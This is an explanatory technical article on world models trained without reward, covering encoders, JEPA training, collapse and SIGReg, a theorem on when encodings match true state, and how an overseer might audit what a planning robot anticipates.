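# World models learned without reward, and whether they reveal what an agent expects to happen

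## What a world model is and what it would mean to audit one

A world model is a learned system that infers the current state of its surroundings from observations and predicts how that state will change, usually given an action. Engineers build world models for robots, driving software and game-playing programs so that an agent can compare the predicted effects of several actions before choosing one. Some world models learn only by predicting what they will observe next, without any signal of which outcomes are good. An overseer who wants to know what an agent expects has reason to look inside such a model because it computes consequences before they occur.

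The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. For example, a robot might have to push a block across a table onto a marked outline. The *state* is the full set of facts that determine what can happen next, here the block's position, orientation and speed, and the position of the arm. The *observation* is what reaches the sensors, here one camera image per time step. It usually contains less information than the state, since a still image shows where the block is but not how fast it is moving. An *action* is a motor command, such as moving the fingertip two centimetres to the left. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot has observed and done so far into its next action. A *reward* is a number that scores each step for a particular task, such as one point for every step the block spends on its outline.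 A *value function* estimates how much more reward the robot will collect from a given state if it follows its policy.

If someone moves the outline to another corner of the table, the reward changes, and with it the value function and the best policy, but the block still slides the same way. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) presents this separation as a main advantage of world models, because an agent can learn once how its surroundings behave and reuse that knowledge under new goals.

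### Encoder, transition model and decoder

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a compact example, which they tested on Push-T, a two-dimensional version of the block task. Its encoder, an image network with about 5 million parameters, turns a camera frame $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, the list of numbers in which the model summarises the situation. Its transition model, with about 10 million parameters, takes the latent state and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent state:

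$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

A rollout is a chain of predictions made by feeding each predicted latent state back into the transition model. It can run many steps ahead without any new camera image. Oh uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model predicts, a useful distinction when checking whether the two agree.

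Many world models also have a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an image. LeWorldModel trains without one. The transition model works just as well when no person can interpret the latent states, so an overseer of a model like this needs another way to interpret them.

Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the latent state, which a model constructs from its observations, need not correspond one to one with the true state of the environment. For example, an encoder that receives a single frame cannot record the block's speed. Some models therefore carry a running memory from step to step, and LeWorldModel gives its transition model several past latent states at once.

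### Three training situations

World models differ in what their training data contain, and the differences limit what anyone can later ask of them.

The simplest training data is video without action labels. Typically the model receives past frames and learns to predict the next one, or its encoding. It can learn from enough clips of people pushing blocks that blocks slow down and do not pass through one another. But Zhu points out that such a predictor implicitly averages over the actions in the data. If the people in the clips push left as often as right, the model's forecast is spread over both, and an overseer cannot use it to predict what a push to the left would do. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, also learned from video without action labels, but it was trained to predict the encodings of hidden patches within a clip.

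Other projects use data that pair each observation with the action taken, still without any reward. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, describes a fixed set of trajectories, each a sequence of camera images and continuous actions. LeWorldModel learns from data of this kind, and it can be queried about particular actions.

A third group of models also learns to predict reward. Dreamer, a family of agents that practise inside their own rollouts, learns to reconstruct its observations as well. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns a model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning. That training doesn't require the latent state to keep a fact that never affects the score. If a cup stands beside the block and knocking the cup over loses no points, a model of MuZero's type can omit the cup from its latent state,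 and then no readout will recover it.

Strictly, "from observation alone" means training on video without actions, but people often use the phrase for any training without reward. Maes and colleagues, for example, write of learning "from observational data", though their training set pairs the frames with actions. The looser usage obscures whether a model can forecast the effect of a chosen action, such as a push.

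"Reward-free" describes the training signal, not the behaviour in the recordings. Maes and colleagues allow trajectories from near-expert demonstrators as well as from random exploration, provided the data cover the environment well enough. A model trained mostly on skilled pushing has few examples from which to learn what clumsy pushing does.

### From 1990 to the reward-free models

World models are older than their reward-free form. In 1990, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* paired two neural networks, a controller that produced actions and a model that learned to predict the controller's next inputs. Those inputs included "pain and pleasure" units that signaled reward, so the model learned to predict reward too. Schmidhuber wanted it to predict the ordinary inputs as well, because an action often leads to pain only through intermediate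 events, and the learning signal has to travel back through them. He also described a deadlock that still matters, in which a controller can settle into repeating one action, so the model never learns what the alternatives would have done.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the idea its modern form. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving. They trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers and another to predict the next 32 from the current ones and the action. Neither network had access to reward. Only the controller that drove the car did, and it had just 867 parameters. It averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. The same kind of controller averaged 632 without the predictive network's internal state as an input.

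Their other experiment used a level of the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions, so the model also had to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. Since they scored the game by survival time, predicting death amounted to predicting reward. When they turned down the randomness of the predictions, the monsters inside the model stopped shooting. Controllers trained there survived an average of 2,086 frames out of 2,100 in the model but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. Someone who inspected the model's predictions to learn what the agent expected would have seen a long, safe run and been misled about the real game.

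Much of the work that followed, including Dreamer and MuZero, brought reward into the model. Work on reward-free models grew largely out of a 2022 proposal by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the encoding of an observation instead of the observation itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied this approach to large-scale video and then to robot planning. LeWorldModel (2026) is small enough to train on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Later that year, *world2vec* claimed to be the first method without reward or image reconstruction to jointly learn explicit dynamics and achieve control in environments with autonomous dynamics, where systems such as a pendulum keep moving when the agent does nothing. *world2vec* acknowledges that its environments are still relatively simple.

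### When does a network have a world model?

All of these systems contain a module that their designers labelled "world model", but researchers use the term in different ways. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning often use it for a transition model together with a reward predictor, a definition that would exclude LeWorldModel, while others use it for any general-purpose simulator. Oh adds a further usage, in which the world model is implicit in a network's internal representations and no separate part makes predictions. Without an agreed test, two people arguing about whether a network "has a world model" may mean different things.

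Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed criteria that an experimenter can check. Their starting point is that good performance is not enough, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table, and calling the table a model of the game would tell nobody anything. They look at the network's internals instead. Write $w$ for the real situation, $\alpha(w)$ for the observation it produces, $f_1$ for the part of the network that turns the observation into internal activity, and $g$ for a function that reads something off that activity. The network contains a world model if

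$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi$ is a simplified description of the world. In the block example $\varphi(w)$ could be the block's position and angle, and the equation requires that $g$ recover them from the network's activity. In practice it only has to hold approximately.

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, and most of the definition's force comes from this. A sufficiently complicated $g$ could work out the block's position from any activity that still contained the image, and success would then reveal something about the image and very little about the network. Li and colleagues add three further conditions:

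- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers the same facts from the raw input. A network that receives the block's coordinates from a sensor in the table fails this condition.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function recovers them from the output. A network whose job is to report the block's position fails.
- It is *causal* if the represented facts determine some varying aspect of what the network outputs.

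The criteria fit the models described above imperfectly. A JEPA outputs another latent state, and a simple function may well recover the block's position from that too. The emergence condition can therefore fail for a reason unrelated to triviality. Li and colleagues also leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can satisfy every condition by representing where the block is now, even if it can't predict where a push would send it. They note that the networks in Ha and Schmidhuber's paper do not necessarily contain a world model by their definition. The definition is still useful for an audit because it separates what a network represents from how well it performs.

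In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) propose a stricter standard that also includes actions. They call a world model faithful if its latent state preserves all the information in the true state and if predicting the effect of an action from the latent state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding the state that follows.

### What the agent anticipates, and what an audit would test

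Suppose that a cup stands close to the block's outline. "What does the robot anticipate?" can then mean three different things.

Auditing a world model can mean checking what it predicts for a given action. Anyone with access to the model can do this by supplying the current image and a command, including commands the robot would never issue. The result describes the model, not how the robot chooses its actions.

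An agent's expectation can mean the anticipated outcome, which is what its world model predicts for the action it chose. A planner that picks an action by comparing rollouts, or simulated futures, makes this prediction before the robot moves. Other agents never make it. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing controller steers directly from the predictive network's internal state, without rolling out any futures. Dreamer uses rollouts to train a policy, which then acts without them. An overseer can still run the model on the action such an agent chose, but the agent itself never computed the resulting forecast.

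It can also mean asking which predicted outcome the choice depended on. Suppose the model predicts that a push will move the block to its outline and also knock the cup off the table. If the planner scores plans only by the block's distance from the outline, a different prediction about the cup would not have changed the choice, even though the robot anticipated both outcomes. This dependence can be harder to determine in real planners. LeWorldModel's planner compares the whole predicted latent state with the encoding of a goal image, so a cup standing upright in that image might influence the choice by an amount that nobody set deliberately. Whether the robot *intended* the cup to fall is a separate question.

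An audit likewise has three parts, each with its own tools. *Content* concerns what the latent state represents, such as whether it represents the cup at all. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model trained to predict a known quantity, such as the cup's position, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the information is present in the activity, though the network may not use it.

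*Accuracy* is how close the predictions are to what actually happens. A common measure is R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and negative means worse.

*Use* concerns whether the represented facts and predictions drive behaviour. Experimenters test this with causal interventions, in which they change a network's internal activity and observe what changes downstream. Li and colleagues recount, for instance, that researchers found a single unit that tracked the writer's sentiment in a network trained on product reviews. When the researchers fixed the unit's value, the network wrote positive or negative text accordingly.

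Success in one part does not guarantee success in the others. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this on a simulated cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. They gave the planner the true state and a perfect simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes for the state kept an R-squared of 1 throughout, so every model would have passed a content test, even though rollout accuracy and reward fell together.

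Success at a task also doesn't show that an agent's predictions are accurate. The same researchers tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, both trained with reward, on three deliberately simple control problems and found that the agents could earn high rewards while their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. They suggest that training on reward permits task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks carry predictive information of their own and compensate for the faulty model. If those networks do compensate, an overseer who reads the world model is reading a component that the agent's success does not depend on.

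## How a model learns to predict without reward, and what it keeps

Without a reward to indicate which facts matter, what a model keeps in its latent state depends heavily on how its designers measure prediction error. They can compare the predicted image with the next image the camera records, or a predicted encoding with the encoding of that image. This choice affects whether an auditor can find any trace of a cup beside the block in the latent state.

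### Reconstructing the observation

A training step starts with a batch of short clips, each a run of camera frames with the actions between them. The model encodes a frame, predicts the next latent state from the recorded push, and decodes that prediction into an image. In its simplest form the loss is the squared difference, summed over pixels, between this image and the frame that actually came next:

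$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(o_t), a_t)) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

An optimiser then changes the weights of all three networks slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch follows.

Dreamer's designers split this work into two terms. Leaving out the term for reward, the loss for one frame is roughly

$$-\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid \text{past}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid \text{past})\big)$$

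The first term is large when the decoder reproduces the frame badly. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the latent state inferred with access to the frame against the one the transition model predicted from earlier frames and actions. This term trains the transition model and discourages the encoder from recording details that the transition model cannot predict.

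Reconstruction forces the latent state to carry information. If the encoder gave every frame the same latent state, the decoder could draw only one image for all of them, and the loss would stay high. But the loss weights every pixel equally. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a cup 20 pixels wide and 20 high covers 400 of 50,176 pixels, less than 1%. A model can leave out the cup with little increase in loss while it uses capacity to reproduce the grain of the table top.

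### Predicting the encoding

A JEPA trains without the decoder. Maes and colleagues train LeWorldModel on batches of 128 clips, each with four frames spaced five time steps apart. The encoder reduces each frame from about 150,000 numbers to 192. The transition model then predicts the encoding of the next frame, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

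The target $z_{t+1}$ comes from the same encoder that the training step is adjusting, so the optimiser can lower the loss either by finding encodings that capture how the block moves or by making all encodings alike. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same 192 numbers for every frame, the transition model outputs those numbers whatever the action, and the loss is exactly zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. A collapsed model contains no information about the block, the cup or anything else, so an auditor cannot tell from a low prediction loss alone whether a model has learned anything about the scene.

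Earlier designs avoided collapse in several ways. V-JEPA computes its targets with a second encoder, which the loss does not adjust directly. The second encoder's weights are a moving average of the first's. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder pretrained on 142 million pictures, so the encoder can't collapse or adapt to the robot's table. PLDM trains its encoder from scratch with a seven-term loss, so users have six weights to tune.

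LeWorldModel needs only one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, pushes the encodings in a batch towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard. SIGReg instead picks 1,024 random directions, projects the encodings onto each one and tests every resulting list of numbers separately. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut, because a distribution that looks Gaussian from every direction is Gaussian as a whole. For projected values $h_1, \dots, h_n$ the test statistic is

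$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{ith_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\,\Big|^2\,dt$$

where $w$ is a weighting function. The average inside the bars describes the distribution of the projected values, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its counterpart for a standard Gaussian. Under collapse all the $h_j$ are equal, so the average has magnitude 1 at every $t$, while the Gaussian term has already dropped to about 0.14 at $t = 2$. That gap keeps the penalty high however well the model predicts, and collapse stops being the cheapest solution.

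The penalty rules out a constant encoding by requiring the 192 numbers to vary, but it doesn't specify what they must vary with, so the encoding can still be incomplete. For example, an encoder could use the numbers to represent the block, the arm and the shadows but leave out the cup.

The penalty may also cause trouble in very simple settings. *Fast LeWorldModel* reports success rates of 87% for LeWorldModel, 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM in Two-Room, where a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target. Maes and colleagues suggest that an encoder has difficulty matching a 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution when the world has only two coordinates. But they also found that probes recover the dot's position from LeWorldModel as well as from PLDM. *Fast LeWorldModel* kept the penalty, changed how the model predicts several steps ahead, and reached 98%. Together these results suggest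 that the problem lies more in the transition model than in the encoding.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect on content in a simulated pushing task. It used a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the latent numbers. When the penalty weight was 0.1 and the model predicted only the next step, the probe recovered the object's position with an R-squared of 0.05. Lowering the weight to 0.02 with the same model design raised the R-squared to 0.85. Keeping the weight at 0.1 but also training the model to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead raised it to 0.90. A developer who tunes such settings for planning success therefore also changes what a linear probe can find, perhaps without noticing.

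### Where the recordings come from

Most reward-free models learn from logged behaviour, and the contents of the logs depend on the policy that produced them. Maes and colleagues used 20,000 expert episodes for Push-T. For Two-Room, they collected 10,000 episodes using a noisy rule that moves the agent straight towards the door and then towards the target. The recordings of a robot arm moving a cube came from a scripted routine. The data for Reacher, in which a two-joint arm must reach a target, came from a policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. LeWorldModel is not given the reward in Reacher, but that reward shaped which arm positions appear in its training data and how often.

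The alternative is to let the agent collect its own data, but then it needs a reason to try unfamiliar things. Schmidhuber noted in 1990 that a controller can repeat one action, so that the model learns nothing about the others. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, rewards exploration without needing a task. They trained a reconstructing world model like Dreamer's, along with several small networks that each predicted the next encoding from the current latent state and action. The networks started from different random weights, so their predictions were similar where the agent had plenty of experience and varied where it had little. The variance among these predictions was the reward for an exploration policy, which the agent trained inside the world model's rollouts. The agent could therefore seek out states it expected to be informative before it had visited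 them.

Disagreement has an advantage over plain prediction error, which would keep an agent watching random flicker on a screen because the flicker never becomes predictable. The small networks eventually all predict the flicker's average, so their disagreement fades and the agent moves on. Sekar and colleagues supplied a task reward only after this exploration phase. During exploration, the agent's reward measures gaps in the model's experience and carries no information about which outcomes are good. This exploration usually covers more than expert logs do, but it doesn't guarantee coverage of any particular action an auditor might later ask about.

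### When an encoding provably matches the world

Preventing collapse does not guarantee that the encoding corresponds to anything real. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that it must under certain conditions. The theorem concerns LeJEPA, the method from which LeWorldModel takes its penalty. LeJEPA pulls together the encodings of two related observations, such as successive frames, while SIGReg keeps the distribution of encodings Gaussian. LeJEPA has no transition model and uses no actions.

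Let $s$ be the list of $N$ true variables, such as the block's position and angle, and let $h(s)$ be the encoding of the image that $s$ produces. The image may depend on the variables in a very complicated way, as long as some encoder could undo it. The theorem assumes the following:

- The true variables are independent of one another, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution.
- From one observation to the next, each variable shrinks by a factor $\rho$ and receives fresh Gaussian noise $\eta$, so that $s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$. The value of $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the same for all variables and equals the correlation between successive values.
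- The encoder outputs exactly $N$ numbers, and SIGReg has succeeded completely, so that the encodings are exactly Gaussian.

Even a block that lies still until something pushes it breaks the second assumption, but the argument is still useful for understanding what this kind of training favours.

Each number in the encoding has mean 0 and variance 1. Expanding the squared distance between successive encodings therefore gives

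$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(s') - h(s)\rVert^2 = 2N - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}[h_i(s')\,h_i(s)]$$

Minimizing the distance between successive encodings is the same as maximizing the correlation between each number in the encoding and its next value. The proof shows which functions of $s$ do this best.

Any such function splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The convenient building blocks are the Hermite polynomials, which for a single variable begin $s$, $s^2-1$ and $s^3-3s$ and are uncorrelated with one another when $s$ is Gaussian. Inserting the transition into the quadratic one gives

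$$\mathbb{E}[s'^2 - 1 \mid s] = \rho^2 s^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(s^2-1)$$

The quadratic part therefore has a correlation of only $\rho^2$ with its next value. The same holds for every degree: a part of degree $d$ keeps a correlation of $\rho^d$, and parts of different degree don't correlate across the step. If a share $w_d$ of a number's variance has degree $d$, its total correlation is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho$$

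with equality only when $w_1 = 1$, that is, when the number is a purely linear function of the true variables.

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear number has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. A number whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$, so it adds 0.236 to the loss, compared with 0.2 for a linear number. Any nonlinear part makes the encoding less predictable, so the best encoding is linear.

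This leaves $h(s) = Qs$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Both halves of the loss are needed to get this result. In one test case, Klindt and colleagues twist a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud into a spiral, turning each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The result is still Gaussian, so only the comparison of successive encodings can detect the twist.

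### What a rotation does to a readout

A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so a planner that ranks plans by distance to a goal would rank them the same way it would using the true variables. A linear probe can also still recover the block's position exactly, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoding. But the auditor needs labelled examples to find the weights, and any single number in the encoding generally mixes block position, cup position and everything else.

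*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows that no further test of the cloud's shape can undo this mixing, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after every rotation. The method instead uses the effects of the latent numbers on the observed variables. If moving the cup changes one set of observed variables and moving the knife beside it changes another, a number that mixes cup and knife affects both sets. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation in which the latent numbers have the fewest effects on observed variables in total. The paper proves that this recovers the true variables, except possibly for their order and signs, provided that no two variables affect exactly the same set and that no effects cancel out by coincidence.

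The method works on a model after training, without labels or a decoder, so it would suit an audit. However, the encoding must already be a rotation of the true variables. The condition about distinct effects is also hard to meet with raw images. If a block can slide anywhere on the table, its horizontal and vertical positions can both change every pixel the block can cover, so pixels alone would not be enough to tell the two apart.

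### Why the guarantee needs a Gaussian world

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. They still assume that the variables are independent, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that the noise has the same strength everywhere. Under these assumptions, if every best encoding is linear, the true variables must be Gaussian.

The proof uses an equation for the functions of a variable that keep their correlation longest. For a variable with probability density $p$ and noise strength $K$, such a function $\varphi$ satisfies

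$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{d}{ds}\big[K\,p\,\varphi'\big] = -\lambda\varphi$$

where $\lambda$ here measures how fast the correlation decays. For the best encoding to be linear, $\varphi = as + b$ has to be a solution. Inserting it gives $aK(\ln p)' = -\lambda(as+b)$, so the slope of $\ln p$ is a straight line in $s$. That makes $\ln p$ a downward parabola and $p$ a Gaussian. For other distributions the slowest function still rises steadily with $s$ but along a curve, so the encoding can preserve the order of positions while distorting the distances between them.

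Gaussian variables are necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. In an appendix, Klindt and colleagues describe worlds where the variables are Gaussian but change by a different rule, and their theorem does not apply to these worlds. The variables also have to change at similar speeds, with the fastest losing its correlation at most twice as quickly as the slowest. Suppose the block drifts slowly, with $\rho = 0.99$, and the fingertip moves faster, with $\rho = 0.9$. The quadratic function of the block's position then has a correlation of about 0.98, which is higher than the fingertip's 0.9. An encoder with two outputs therefore does best by using both for the block and leaving out the fingertip. Klindt and colleagues saw this kind of substitution in their simulations.

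An encoder also omits variables when it has too few outputs. When the encoder had fewer outputs than the eight true variables, it recovered about as many variables as it had outputs and represented the others poorly, rather than storing all eight less precisely. The paper leaves open what determines which variables the encoder recovers.

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem comes with a bound on the error. If the loss exceeds its ideal value by $\delta$, and the covariance of the encodings differs from the ideal by $\varepsilon$, then for some rotation $Q$

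$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(s) - Qs\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

If each true variable has a variance of 1, $\varepsilon = 0$, and the excess loss is 0.01, the bound is about 0.06 when $\rho = 0.9$ and about 0.76 when $\rho = 0.99$. The distortion can therefore be large even with a small excess loss when successive frames are nearly identical.

### What happened with a goal-directed policy

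Klindt and colleagues made synthetic data that met the assumptions by mixing up to 2,048 Gaussian variables with a nonlinear function. A linear readout of the learned encoding recovered the variables with an R-squared above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, R-squared fell to 0.663, but a larger batch raised it to 0.9994.

The test on Reacher is more informative about practice. The arm's true state is two joint angles. The researchers trained the same kind of encoder on rendered images of the arm under two conditions. In the first, they sampled pairs of joint angles directly from the Gaussian process in the theorem. In the second, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes of the reward-trained policy that had also supplied LeWorldModel's data. They then scored how well linear fits predicted the encoding from the true state and each joint angle from the encoding.

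| Training pairs | State to encoding (R-squared) | Encoding to first joint | Encoding to second joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, $\rho = 0.99$ | 0.95 | 0.95 (joints combined) | 0.95 (joints combined) |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 2 frames apart | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Policy, 4 frames apart | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
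| Policy, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Policy, 32 frames apart | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise the first column of scores, which never exceeds 0.5 for the policy's data. An auditor would care more about the other two columns, because they measure what a linear probe can recover. The probe recovers both joints fairly well with frames eight steps apart, but with adjacent frames it recovers the first joint and nothing about the second.

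The joints' unequal speeds may account for much of this. At two frames apart, the correlation between successive values was 0.999 for the first joint and 0.996 for the second, so the second lost its correlation about four times as fast, more than the permitted factor of two. At 16 frames apart, the ratio was close to two, and both joints were readable. But Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the policy's data broke several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, and they wrapped around at the joint limits. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the loss came from the policy pursuing a goal.

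Klindt and colleagues conclude that exploration for pretraining should resemble a random walk with equal spread in all directions. That advice goes beyond their experiment, in which no agent explored and the researchers placed the simulated arm wherever the Gaussian process required. A robot can't make a block and a cup move randomly and independently of each other, and an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states, as in Plan2Explore, doesn't follow a random walk.

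LeWorldModel itself learned from those Reacher episodes and still reached the target in 86% of trials in the comparison by *Fast LeWorldModel*. The theorem doesn't cover it, because it takes actions as input and has 192 outputs. Knowing the action could help it keep fast variables, since a quick arm movement is predictable once the command is known. In a synthetic test with eight variables, adding a learned transition model barely changed recovery (0.989 without one, 0.988 with a nonlinear one). No proof covers the nonlinear case, however, because a flexible transition model could compensate for a distorted encoding. Even where all its assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only what the latent state contains, not whether the model's rollouts correctly predict the effects of actions.

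### What each objective leaves an auditor to find

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, directly compared training on reward with training on prediction. Its test bed, TurboSens, simulates a turbofan engine and exposes the engine's true condition, so the researchers could check whether an encoder had recovered it. That condition has two parts, wear and fouling. Wear builds up slowly. Fouling is a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear from the sensors, and the agent's maintenance actions sometimes clear the fouling.

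The researchers trained one encoder with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from reward. It tracked the fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the wear. A JEPA encoder recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling. JEPA training favors slowly changing variables, which would explain this result, though the simulator differs from the theorem's world in many ways.

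An overseer of the PPO agent could probably tell why it ordered a cleaning but would learn little about whether the engine was wearing out. The JEPA encoder makes wear easier to find, but not the fouling that prompts the agent's maintenance decisions. The researchers did better by training the JEPA encoder first, freezing it and then training a PPO policy on top. This matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and improved the recovery of wear. It is unclear why the policy did well, since it must react to fouling and the encoder supposedly ignores it. The frozen encoder may have kept enough information about fouling for the policy to use, or the default reward may not require tracking it closely.

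The content of a JEPA's latent state depends on what the model has to predict, as well as on its objective. Tan and colleagues gave one model a robot finger's touch readings as input and could not recover the object's stiffness from its latent state (R-squared of −0.01). For another model, which never received touch readings but had to predict them, the R-squared was 0.43. Including a sensor among the inputs is therefore weak evidence that the latent state holds what the sensor measures, and the prediction targets are a better guide.

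These results suggest that a model could lose the cup beside the block for different reasons, depending on how it was trained. A reconstructing model may lose it because it covers few pixels, but should keep anything large and visible, whether or not it matters to the task. A JEPA isn't biased towards large objects, but it may drop a cup that moves quickly or unpredictably and keep a slow change in the lighting. Training on reward pushes the encoder to keep the cup only if knocking it over changes the score. An auditor who finds no cup in the latent state should therefore check the training objective before concluding that the robot's camera missed it.

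## How an agent plans with a model that contains no reward

A world model trained without reward can predict where a push will send the block, but it doesn't rank one resting place above another. The person using the robot supplies the goal at the time of use, usually as an image, such as one of the block lying on its outline. The same encoder that processes the live camera image converts the goal image into a latent state $z_g$, which becomes the target. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted result lies close to $z_g$.

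LeWorldModel scores a candidate sequence of $H$ actions by the squared distance between the last state of its rollout and the goal:

$$C(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_g\rVert^2$$

No planner can try every possible sequence, so most of these systems search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The planner keeps a normal distribution for each number in the action sequence. It draws a batch of sequences from these distributions, rolls each one out through the transition model and scores the final states. Then it keeps the few best sequences, resets each distribution's mean and spread to match them, and draws again. After several rounds, the distributions narrow around sequences whose predicted final states score well.

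The robot executes only the first action or first few actions in its plan, then takes a new image and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Each new plan starts from a real image, so errors in earlier predictions don't carry over.

### One round with four candidates

Suppose the latent state has only two numbers. The current image encodes to (0, 0) and the goal image to (3, 2). Each action is a push with two components, and this toy transition model simply adds the push to the state. The planner draws four sequences of two pushes:

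| Candidate | First push | Second push | Predicted states | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0), then (2, 2) | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1), then (4, 1) | 2 |
| C | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1), then (−1, 2) | 16 |
| D | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 2), then (1, 3) | 5 |

The planner keeps A and B. Their first pushes average (1.5, 0.5) and their second pushes average (1.5, 1), so these become the new means. The new spreads are 0.5 for both components of the first push, and 0.5 and 1 for those of the second. Most of the next batch will therefore fall between and around A and B.

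If the planner stopped here and used the means as its plan, the rollout would pass through (1.5, 0.5) and end at (3, 1.5), with a cost of 0.25, lower than that of any of the four candidates. The robot would make the push (1.5, 0.5), look again and plan again.

Averaging doesn't always help. If A took the block round the left side of a cup and B took it round the right, the average could send the block straight into the cup. Later rounds would usually correct this, because sequences that hit the cup would score badly and the distributions would shift to one side.

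### What the planner leaves for an overseer to read

The anticipated outcome in this loop is the rollout of the sequence the planner chooses, here the path to (3, 1.5). This rollout can be computed before the robot moves, so an overseer could inspect it and stop the robot. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system whose planner returns the mean of its final distributions, as in the example above. The planner may never have rolled out that exact sequence, so logging the anticipated outcome accurately requires one extra rollout of the mean.

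The planner also computes a prediction and a score for every candidate it rejects. An auditor could use a log of these to check whether the planner ever evaluated a gentler push that left the cup standing, and how much worse that push scored. In Assran and colleagues' system, each predicted state has about 360,000 numbers and the planner scores 8,000 candidates for every action, so storing all the predictions would take about 11.5 gigabytes per action at four bytes per number. But each candidate action is only seven numbers long, so an auditor can keep the candidates, the model and the starting state, and recompute any prediction later.

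The log has to come from the actual run, because CEM draws its candidates at random and a rerun can choose a different route. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two search budgets on Push-T, the block-pushing task. A planner that scored 2,400 sequences per decision followed different trajectories from one that scored 9,000, though both succeeded in 96% of trials. The predicted final state in a logged rollout may also result from pushes that the robot never makes, because it replans after its first action or first few.

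Even a complete log consists of latent numbers, which a person can't check without a readout. Few systems provide one. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 whose models let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model was running.

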